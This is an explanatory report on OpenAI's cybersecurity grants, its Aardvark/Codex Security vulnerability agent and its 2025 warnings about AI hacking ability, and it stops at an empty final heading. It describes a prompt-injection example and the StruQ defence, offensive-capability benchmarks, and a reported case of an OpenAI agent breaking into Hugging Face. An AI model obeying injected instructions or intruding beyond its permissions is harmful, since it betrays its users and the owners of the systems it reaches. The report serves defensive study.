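# OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and its 2025 warnings about AI hacking ability

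## Grants for cyber defenders, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has given money and free use of its models to people who defend computer systems. Over the same period, its models became much better at hacking. In late 2025, the company warned that future models might reach a level of hacking ability for which its safety policy requires special safeguards. The grants and the warnings both concern the ability to find weak points in software.

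A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the owner did not intend, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed, so users have no patch to install. Flaws that become public usually receive a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue, such as CVE-2023-40283 for a flaw in Linux.

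Security knowledge is dual use: it helps both defenders and attackers. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to write an exploit to show that the flaw is real. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch the code, or may want to break into someone else's system.

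The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models and deciding which safeguards they need. The company published the first version in December 2023 and a revision in April 2025. The framework covers areas including cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. The revision has two capability levels, High and Critical. Models at either level need special safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a classification, and the company's leadership decides.

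### The 2023 program

OpenAI opened the Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, before it introduced the framework. The program aimed to let defenders benefit from new AI abilities before anyone else, develop ways to measure how good models are at security work, and raise the level of discussion about AI and security. OpenAI planned to distribute $1 million in increments of $10,000, enough for at most 100 grants, as cash, API credits (prepaid use of its models) or an equivalent. It suggested 16 kinds of project, including automatic patching, decoy systems that trap intruders, and tools for moving old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

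OpenAI would not consider offensive security projects, and it expected applicants to license or distribute their results for the greatest public benefit. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals, and OpenAI may name the applicants in its promotional material. Recipients may not sell credits, transfer them or exchange them for cash.

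At the launch, OpenAI also responded to an old saying in the field that defence must be right every time while an attacker needs to be right only once. It replied that attackers may have more freedom, but defenders' coordination towards a common goal is more valuable. This is more a hope than a rebuttal, because a company with ten thousand machines has ten thousand places to make a mistake, and goodwill among defenders does not lower that number.

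In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) tries to show how AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to find and fix flaws before release, when attackers can't yet exploit them. Saxe also suspects that defenders gain more from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already get into any organisation by traditional means. As evidence, he says attackers have had AI for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations, but deception is only one of many techniques and has little to do with finding flaws in code.

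### Who received the grants

OpenAI received over 600 applications in the grant program's first year, according to *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). By March 2025, according to *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), it had reviewed over a thousand and funded 28 projects, an acceptance rate of less than 3%. OpenAI didn't give grant amounts in either update, but if the whole $1 million had gone to those 28 projects, the average grant would have been about $36,000.

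Outsiders have little information for judging how OpenAI selects grant recipients. Its terms leave the choice to its sole discretion. In the 2024 update it named eight recipients (five university groups, two companies and one individual), and in 2025 it gave the total without a list. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* form gives some idea of its preferences, which include small, well-executed projects over broad ones and data showing where current models fall short. On the same form OpenAI mentions "thousands of applications in previous rounds" and warns that it cannot reply to everyone.

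The 2025 update set five new priorities:

- finding and patching software flaws with AI
- keeping private training data from leaking out of models
- detecting and responding to advanced, persistent intruders
- making AI work accurately and reliably with existing security tools
- protecting AI agents against sophisticated attacks

OpenAI also introduced microgrants, which are API credits for quick prototypes. The priorities on training data and agents concern the protection of AI systems themselves, as do the projects of three of the eight recipients named in 2024. Part of the program therefore funds research that OpenAI needs for its own products. Others can still benefit from that research, especially when the results are public, but "empowering defenders" is an incomplete description of the program.

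David Wagner's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, works on prompt injection, an attack on applications built around a language model. These applications often combine the developer's instructions and outside data into a single string of text. A program that screens job applicants might send the model an instruction to score a résumé from 1 to 10, followed by the résumé. An applicant can hide a line in the résumé that says to disregard the instructions and print 10. The model may well follow that line because it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data.

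*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Wagner's lab, dealt with this by putting instructions and data in separate channels, as database designers had done against a similar attack. A front-end program separates the instruction from the data with reserved symbols, and removes those symbols from the data so that an outsider cannot forge them. The researchers then trained the model on examples where the data contained stray instructions and the correct response ignored them.

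On a small version of Meta's Llama model, the new defence cut the success rate of the strongest hand-written attack from 96% to zero without lowering the quality of ordinary answers. A plain warning in the prompt cut it only to 83%. Automated attacks were harder to stop. The success rate fell from 97% to 9% for one that uses a language model to refine its wording, but only from 97% to 58% for another that uses the target model's internal calculations to search for effective strings. Both need over a hundred times more computing than the simple attacks. The defence does not suit chatbots, because their users are unlikely to label which parts of a message are instructions.

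Chen and colleagues credit OpenAI as one of nine funders, alongside the National Science Foundation, Google and others. They do not name the grant program or an amount, so the paper does not show what the grant paid for. Several months after the first version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a related idea, the "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI built it into GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of their own scheme, though they do not claim that one led to the other.

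*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, a Boston University study by Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), tested whether eight language models could find flaws in 228 code samples, 30 of them from real projects. Some samples were patched versions of flawed programs, and the models often reported flaws that had already been fixed. The models also relied on surface cues. All of them judged safe uses of strcat, a C function with a bad reputation, to be vulnerable, and judged unsafe uses of strncat, its supposedly safer relative, to be safe. In robustness tests, small changes such as renaming a variable or adding a library function led GPT-4 to wrong answers in 17% of cases.

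The paper's conclusion is now outdated, a possibility left open by the "(Yet?)" in its title. *Daybreak* is OpenAI's 2026 brand for cyber-defence models, products and subsidised access. On the Daybreak page, the company reports that AI and human experts reviewing 65 open-source programs have produced 661 patches, 458 of which the programs' maintainers have accepted.

The Boston study is less clearly tied to the grant than the Berkeley study. OpenAI's 2024 update named Saad Ullah and two co-authors, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun, and described their work as improving the ability of models to detect and fix flaws, but did not name a paper. The connection to the 2023 study is inferred from the people and the subject.

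A third recipient shows how hard the ban on offensive projects is to apply. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were exploring how to automate red-teaming, or attacking a system with permission to test it. They were also studying how AI agents perform in capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles solved by breaking into a prepared system and retrieving a hidden string. Both projects involve attack techniques, but they also fit the program's second aim, because measuring a model's hacking ability requires letting it hack something. In practice OpenAI seems to have judged projects by their purpose rather than their methods, which is probably the only way to apply the ban.

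### From $1 million to $1 billion

In February 2026 OpenAI committed a further $10 million through the grant program. This was ten times the original fund, but it was all in API credits, and OpenAI wanted teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI made the commitment as it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives verified defenders fuller use of its models' security abilities.

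OpenAI named four companies as the first recipients in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Socket and Semgrep work on securing the components that developers use to build software, and Calif and Trail of Bits employ specialists in finding flaws. The 2023 program had mostly backed people with an idea to test, while this money went to firms that could use a lot of model time at once. That makes sense if the goal is to fix flaws quickly, but it leaves less room for a university lab with an untried defence. On its Daybreak page, OpenAI also lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, with Trail of Bits and Calif again among the partners. OpenAI does not say whether the $17 million includes the $10 million.

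On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger commitment of $1 billion to help organisations with few security resources (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Those eligible include water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI planned to start in the United States and extend the offer to partner countries within weeks. It wanted recipients to use the whole sum within six months, by early March 2027.

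The $1 billion commitment is separate from the grant program. OpenAI had explicitly linked the $10 million to the program, but did not mention the program when it announced the $1 billion. Applicants for the new money apply through the Daybreak website. It supports organisations that have their own systems to protect, while the grants support people who study or repair software for others.

It is less clear what the $1 billion consists of. OpenAI's announcement describes it in one place as subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as just subsidised access. The Daybreak page calls it "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* interpreted the sum narrowly, as credit for OpenAI's own products. The same article described it as a thousand times the amount OpenAI had offered after recent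 attacks on American water systems, which was up to $1 million.

Credits and cash of the same face value differ in what recipients can buy and what OpenAI spends. A utility that receives $100,000 in cash can hire an engineer, replace an old controller or buy a competitor's product, while $100,000 in credits only lets it run OpenAI's models. The computing behind each request may cost OpenAI much less than the price it charges, and credits that recipients never use cost it nothing.

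The price can also change. A week after the announcement, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI offered every verified government body in the United States half-price use of Daybreak Blue, the version of the service that runs on its general-purpose models. If a city receives credits for use that would cost $100,000 at the standard commercial price, it could now have bought the same use for $50,000, so the credits save it only half their stated value. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that OpenAI has not said how large a discount the $1 billion represents, so the figure conveys the scale of the gesture but not how much recipients stand to gain.

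A count of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes, would help because it does not depend on price. In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. The company gave no token count when it announced the billion.

### The case for hurrying, and the objections

OpenAI's reason for the six-month target is what it calls the defender's window. Its October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, argues that advances in AI now give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage, which they should use to find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already called for urgent joint action by industry and government in *The Defender’s Window*. More than a hundred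 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, had also called for it in an open letter of 27 August, which Coker (2026) described in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*.

The argument assumes that defenders can use early access to repair systems before attackers catch up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, although it sees much that they can do. Flaws take longer to repair than to find. The Next Web recalled that Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month, faster than anyone could patch them. It added that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers." In its view, most eligible organisations have nobody to read what the software reports.

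Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that many of these organisations need more workers who understand the physical equipment they are defending. Model access and training do not supply these workers.

OpenAI acknowledged in its September announcement that access to capable models is useful only if defenders have the training and support to use them. It therefore began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides threat warnings and other help to thousands of American public bodies. The pilot gives an initial group of defenders access to models and hands-on assistance. OpenAI is also placing its models in more than 35 products and services from other companies, so that some defenders can get them through suppliers they already use. These measures are sensible, but their scale is unknown.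 As Help Net Security noted, OpenAI has not said how large the pilot's first group is. The company did report that utilities serving more than half of the American population took part in a meeting that week, but that figure measures attendance, not how many received help.

The commercial motive is harder to dismiss. The Next Web observed that the subsidy lowers the cost of defence for organisations with no security budget, but also installs OpenAI's models in the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. A utility that builds its security routine around Daybreak for six months will have to decide whether to pay to keep it. The timing also drew comment. OpenAI announced the US$1 billion on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for cyber capability. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*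 (2026) that the company was under scrutiny after one of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's stated reason is that it is starting "where the gap is greatest", with defenders who have large responsibilities and small budgets. It did not address the commercial question in the announcement. OpenAI could have both motives, and a free tool that finds a real flaw in a water system is worth having whatever its maker hopes to sell later. The Next Web proposed judging the effort at the end of the six months by how far the number of organisations using Daybreak has grown from about 2,000 in September towards 20,000. That count would not measure whether vulnerabilities are being fixed faster, which OpenAI calls the goal.

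## Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for software flaws

Aardvark is an AI agent that reads a program's code, looks for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs. OpenAI announced it on 30 October 2025, after using it on its own code for several months. At launch it ran on GPT-5 and was open only to invited partners. It was still in private beta when OpenAI promoted it in a December 2025 post that warned about future models' hacking ability. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, and Daybreak customers can use it.

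### From code to patch

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* sets out the agent's work in four steps:

1. The agent reads the whole repository (a program's code and the record of past changes) and writes a threat model, an account of what the program has to protect and where an attacker could get in.
2. It checks each new commit, or saved change, against the threat model and the rest of the code. When a team first connects a repository, the agent also searches the history for old flaws.
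3. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an exploit can do no harm.
4. It gets a patch from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scans the patch and attaches it to the finding for a person to review.

Teams can also edit the threat model, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*. This is useful because code alone may not show whether a program is exposed to the internet or runs on a private network.

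Older techniques need less understanding of the program. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether any crash it. It can easily miss a flaw that shows one customer of a website another's invoices, because nothing crashes. Software composition analysis lists the outside components in a program and looks each one up in a catalogue of known flaws, so it cannot find a flaw that nobody has recorded.

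Static analysis traces data through code without running it, from where outsiders can supply input to the operations where bad input does damage. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives an example of what this can miss. A website receives an address to send the user to, checks it against a list of permitted sites, decodes any special characters in it and then redirects the user. A static analyser can detect the check. But the check comes before the decoding, so an attacker may be able to get a forbidden address past it in encoded form. Express, a framework for building websites, had a related flaw in 2024.

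Codex Security tries to prove that such a check fails by extracting the few relevant lines and writing a small fuzzer for them. For harder cases, it can use a solver, a program that works out whether any input meets a given set of conditions. The agent does use fuzzing, then, although OpenAI said at launch that it does not rely on the technique.

### What OpenAI's figures show

In OpenAI's launch tests, Aardvark found 92% of the flaws in benchmark repositories. Some of the flaws were already known, and OpenAI had planted others. The 92% measures recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds, not precision, the share of its alarms that are real.

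If two scanners each find 23 of the 25 flaws in a program, both have a recall of 92%, but their precision can differ. If the first raises 31 alarms, 8 of them false, its precision is 74%. If the second raises 223 alarms, 200 of them false, its precision is 10%, and someone working through its list would have to check almost ten alarms for every real flaw.

At launch, OpenAI published neither a precision figure nor the number of flaws in the test. Known flaws are also an imperfect test, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. The ten CVEs that OpenAI reported at the same time are better evidence that the agent could find new flaws in other people's software, but they do not show how much code it had to search or how many of its reports were wrong.

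OpenAI's March 2026 figures were much larger. It reported that over 30 days the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI did not say how many of these the code's owners had confirmed, and the agent tests findings in a sandbox only where it can.

OpenAI said critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits and took this as a sign that the agent kept noise down, but the share would be just as low if most of those findings were wrong. For example, if the commits really contained only 100 critical flaws, at least 692 of the 792 critical findings would be false or overrated.

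OpenAI also reported that false positive rates fell by more than half during the beta, and that the agent now overrates severity 90% less often. Both figures suggest that the tool improved, but neither gives its error rate. Halving the rate of false positives could mean going from 80 false alarms in every hundred to 40, or from 10 to 5. A team could tolerate 5, but at 40 it would still spend much of its time on flaws that do not exist.

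OpenAI counted fourteen CVEs, "with dual reporting on two", but listed sixteen. Someone else may also have reported two of the flaws. The Hacker News sorted most of the list by project, and seven of the sixteen were in one program, Thorium. Others were in GnuTLS and GnuPG, which many systems use for encryption.

### Independent tests

Two tests from October 2026 found much lower recall than 92%, though both had strict rules about what counted as finding a flaw.

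*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 265 cases from the history of widely used software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In nearly all of them, a real change had introduced a vulnerability. The researchers, most of them at the University of Illinois, showed each change to an agent and gave credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the flaws when it ran in the company's ordinary coding tool. When it ran in Codex Security, the same model found 47.5%, at about five times the cost.

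Codex Security found fewer of the target flaws than the ordinary tool, mostly because it returned more empty reports (72, against 41). When it did report something, it identified the target flaw in 126 of 193 cases, almost the same share as the ordinary tool's 148 of 224. It is hard to see what Codex Security gained by reporting less often, though a product designed to limit false alarms might reasonably accept missing more flaws.

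Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, and an agent that missed the target may have described some other real flaw. They also ran Codex Security as a static scan, so the test did not cover its attempts to trigger flaws in a sandbox. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the security tool. The newer GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% of the targets with the ordinary coding tool.

In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured precision. They work for Snyk, which sells a competing scanner, and they tested that scanner alongside the others on 108 flaws in 20 web applications. To get credit, a tool generally had to locate both the point where an attacker's input enters and the operation where it does damage, each to within two lines.

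| Tool | Flaws matched, of 108 | Findings reported | Share of findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 20.9% |
| Claude Code's security review, with Opus 5 at its higher effort setting | 85 | 114 | 74.6% |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 20.8% |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 221 | 15.8% |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 12.7% |

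The two-line rule explains much of Codex Security's poor result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it identified the right file for 80 of the 108 flaws, but it tended to point a few lines above the dangerous operation, often at the start of the function. In one application, it reported line 10 when the fault was on line 16. A programmer reading the report would probably still find the fault, but software that acts on the line number would not.

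The shares in the last column are also lower bounds, because a finding outside the list of 108 may still be real. Tal and colleagues checked some of these extra findings and confirmed seven real flaws, all of which Codex Security had found and Snyk's own scanner had not reported. The test therefore doesn't show that four-fifths of Codex Security's alarms are false, but it doesn't support a recall near 92% either.

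Snyk's scanner and Claude Code together matched 101 of the 108, more than either did alone. OpenAI recommends keeping existing scanners alongside Codex Security in *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*.

### The burden on maintainers

False alarms especially burden the maintainers of open-source software, who often work in very small teams and accept reports from anyone. OpenAI acknowledged this in March 2026, after maintainers told the company that they had enough vulnerability reports but too many were poor.

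Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In the slides for his October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he examined one such report, which named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened, with an invented debugging session as proof. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws.

OpenAI's validation step addresses this kind of report, because an agent that has to trigger a crash cannot simply make one up. For flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also requires a security engineer to review every automated finding before it goes out, and the first report is private.

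The policy sets no strict timetable for publishing flaws. Many researchers publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, to stop software makers from leaving users exposed. OpenAI argued that rigid deadlines put pressure on developers, and it expected tools like Aardvark to find more and more bugs. That is a fair concern for a volunteer with many bugs to fix, but the policy is equally lenient towards a large company that delays a fix. OpenAI can still publish without the maker's consent if attackers are already using the flaw or if it judges that the maker has not acted diligently.

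OpenAI also promised free scanning for selected non-commercial open-source projects. By March 2026 the offer had become part of Codex for OSS, which gives maintainers free ChatGPT accounts, code review and Codex Security. A month later the program had reached more than 1,000 projects, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026).

Stenberg said that by autumn 2026 invented reports had become rare, but good ones were arriving in large numbers. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Several people may run the same tools and report the same flaw. He thinks AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security. A sandbox test helps only partly, because it can show that an input crashes a program but not always that an attacker could supply that input.

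In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that Anthropic's free scanner, a rival to OpenAI's, sent the curl project a single email on 5 November 2026 with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low severity. Many came with suggested patches. The project had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thought other people with similar tools would probably have reported the same flaws anyway.

### Counting fixes

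During 2026 OpenAI began to count fixes as well as findings. SiliconANGLE reported that by April the company was crediting Codex Security with contributing to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. A fix is better evidence than a finding because someone thought the code was worth changing, though "contributing to" could describe either a small or a large role in the fix.

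OpenAI launched Daybreak, which includes Codex Security, on 11 May, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. In June, OpenAI said the cloud version had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had classed over 500,000 as fixed. The 70,000 figure is safer to rely on because OpenAI did not explain how the automatic check works. A finding might disappear because a programmer repaired the flaw, but also because someone deleted the code for another reason, or because the alarm was false and a later scan did not repeat it.

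OpenAI said in the same announcement that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. It introduced Patch the Planet, a project founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, which pays specialists to work with open-source maintainers. The specialists check the findings and patches and remove duplicates before anything reaches the maintainers. More than 30 projects signed up, including curl and Python. The arrangement is sensible, but it implies that the agent's own validation is not enough for maintainers with little time.

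Access has widened more slowly than the publicity might suggest. In July OpenAI published the code of a version that programmers can run from the command line. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, objected that only approved customers could use the scanner behind it. In September OpenAI added always-on review of new commits on GitHub, the code-hosting service, to the cloud version, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*. The cloud version remains a research preview, but OpenAI now charges for it by the amount of text the model processes.

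The most informative results come from the open-source work. In October 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak page listed 858 issues found in 41 projects and 263 patches written, of which maintainers had accepted 143 (54%). In the later Daybreak totals, which cover 65 projects, the acceptance rate is 69%. Some of the remaining patches may still be waiting for an answer. Human experts vet the findings and patches first, so the acceptance rate reflects their work as well as the agent's.

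## The warnings of late 2025 and the Frontier Risk Council

Less than three weeks after announcing Aardvark, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated 18 November, describes it as the most capable at cybersecurity that OpenAI had released. OpenAI rated the model below High but expected later models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

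OpenAI gave its second warning on 10 December in a blog post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The company said it was now planning and testing as though each new model could reach High.

This was a rule for planning, and it did not mean that OpenAI expected its next model to qualify as High. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a day later and said in the system card that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High. The company also gave no date in the warning for the first High model, as Axios noted. The November forecast proved right within three months, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that its next model would reach Critical, the level above High.

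### Two definitions of High

In the November card, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do this by automating operations from first entry to final goal against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

The December post defines High differently. A model qualifies if it can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

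The first December condition is narrower than the November wording, which does not require the flaws to be unknown or the systems to be well defended. The second condition is broader. Suppose a criminal gang breaks into a factory's network, using a model only to write the tool that hides the gang's traffic. The model might not be High under the November wording because it automated only one step, but it arguably gave the meaningful help that the second December condition describes.

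OpenAI treated the two definitions as one standard. Its GPT-5.2 card, since updated, gives the November definition and then introduces the December conditions with "Concretely, this means". This wording leaves open how much help is meaningful. A month before the post, Anthropic had reported that suspected Chinese state hackers used its Claude Code tool to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations, according to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*. If "meaningfully assist" is read broadly, some models already on sale might have met the standard.

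OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The framework has three tiers of cyber risk and returns to the November wording for the second. It puts "material technical assistance" to attacks that use known methods in the lowest tier, so helping the gang with a familiar technique would not be enough for the second.

### Three tests and their limits

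OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It chose three tests to measure these skills.

The first consists of professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The model gets a Linux computer with common hacking tools and must retrieve a hidden string, for example by breaking into a web server or defeating a flawed encryption scheme. Each challenge requires at least two linked steps that the model cannot copy from a textbook. But the challenges are designed to be solvable, while a real intruder has no guarantee that a way in exists. The challenges are also public, so the model's training data may include solutions.

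CVE-Bench, a public test, uses real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 tasks because it had technical trouble with the rest. OpenAI did not tell the model what the flaw was or show it the application's code, so the model had to probe the application from outside. The score counts single attempts, because an attacker who fails repeatedly is easier to notice. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward. The test also covers only web applications, and flaws in operating systems can matter more.

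The third test, Cyber Range, is the most realistic. The model has to plan an intrusion into a simulated network and exploit several weaknesses in combination to reach a goal. In one scenario, it breaks into a web application and then moves into the system that manages a company's user accounts. The November card reports GPT-5's results on four scenarios, all of which it failed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed those four and two new ones, but failed the hardest, in which it had to control a machine through an unreliable connection and then gain higher privileges on it.

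Passing Cyber Range requires only one success in 16 trials. The simulated networks also have no defenders to notice an intruder and shut it out, and they contain less clutter than real networks, which makes the right path easier to find.

For these reasons, OpenAI held that excelling on all three tests was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. Even if a model does well on all three, OpenAI still has to judge whether it could cope with an alert defender and a messy network, which none of the tests measures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on two of the tests, as OpenAI found its CVE-Bench results too inconsistent and its CTF score was below the company's threshold.

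### From 27% to 76%

Most news reports repeated the results from the CTF challenges. According to the December post, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The scoring is more generous than a simple success rate, so 76% does not mean that the model succeeds in three out of four attempts.

The November card reports a measure called pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of failing all 12 is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so its chance of at least one success is about 72%. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and took the score "over the best set". If that means it chose the most favourable 12, a single success anywhere in the 16 would count, and the chance would rise to about 81%.

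If all the challenges were equally hard, a score of 27% would correspond to a success rate of about 2.6% on each attempt, and 76% to about 11%. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so these figures are not estimates of the models' actual success rates. But they show that the headline score can rise a lot while a model still fails most of its attempts. On these numbers, the success rate for each attempt would have grown fourfold, faster than the headline score.

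The choice of starting point also made the rise look steeper. XBOW (2025), a security vendor, pointed out that GPT-5 had done slightly worse than its predecessor, o3, in OpenAI's own CTF tests. The rise from o3, which OpenAI released in April, was slightly smaller and took seven months instead of three.

The two models also worked under different conditions. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Hacking fills it quickly because the model runs many commands, and each can return pages of output. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained in compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model can continue in a fresh window. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows in these tests and named this ability as one of the main causes of its higher scores. In the December post, OpenAI did not mention context windows or the number of attempts.

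The improvement is real despite the difference in conditions, since an attacker who uses the model gets compaction too. But the difference suggests that much of the gain was in persistence. There is some support for this in the GPT-5.2 system card, where OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 11 percentage points lower on CVE-Bench than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and pointed out that the older model could work across several context windows.

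CTF scores also depend heavily on which challenges a model faces and how the testers set it up. GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's test. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered the same model in live competitions against people. In one of the year's hardest events, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world.

### Irregular's different result

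Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did no better than GPT-5 on 41 tasks in attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Irregular described the new model's abilities as similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. It concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and showed no sign that it could automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A gap of three tasks in 41 could easily be chance, so "similar" is the safer description.

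However, Irregular did not make full use of compaction because it had the software but too little time to experiment with it. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might have scored higher otherwise. If the model had improved mainly in persistence, Irregular's test would have shown little of the improvement. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since the new model may have been about as skilled as GPT-5 but able to keep working for longer.

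Irregular's next results also suggest that the set-up matters. In December it allowed 1,000 turns per task for GPT-5.2, compared with only 50 for GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's card for that model. GPT-5.2's average success rate on network attacks was 100%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The two models performed about equally in OpenAI's own tests, so much of the jump probably came from changes in the tasks or the set-up.

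In the December results, each success cost $3.70 to $12.90 on average, depending on the type of task. Those figures include the cost of failed runs, so an attacker can afford to use a model that usually fails.

Detection is the greater obstacle for attackers. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the models' ability to work for long periods was the "forcing function" behind the warning, because it makes brute-force attacks possible. He added that any defended environment would catch such attacks "pretty easily". Organisations with nobody to read the alerts could still miss them.

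OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max not be classified as High. It also urged the company's leadership to make the cyber tests harder, speed up work on safeguards and make sure that outside testers could bring out a model's full ability. Finally, it recommended considering whether models might cause harm in ways that the framework's two routes to High did not cover. The phrase "meaningfully assist" appeared three weeks later and may be a response to that final recommendation, though OpenAI did not say so.

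### What OpenAI promised

In the December post, OpenAI described measures that it was already taking and others that it planned:

- training models to refuse clear abuse while still helping defenders and students
- monitoring use of its models, and blocking suspicious requests or sending them to weaker models
- having outside experts try to break through all of its safeguards together
- giving verified defenders access to stronger security abilities
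- offering free Aardvark scans to some open-source projects
- setting up an advisory Frontier Risk Council
- agreeing on likely threats with other AI companies
- exploring further cybersecurity grants

OpenAI acknowledged that no system could prevent all misuse without severely restricting defensive work. In February 2026, it acted on several of its plans by launching Trusted Access for Cyber and committing the $10 million in grant credits.

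The work with other companies took place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that published its guidance in the same month. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to describe the steps an attacker must complete, using attack models that security teams already know. It also recommends updating these descriptions regularly as AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

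### The Frontier Risk Council

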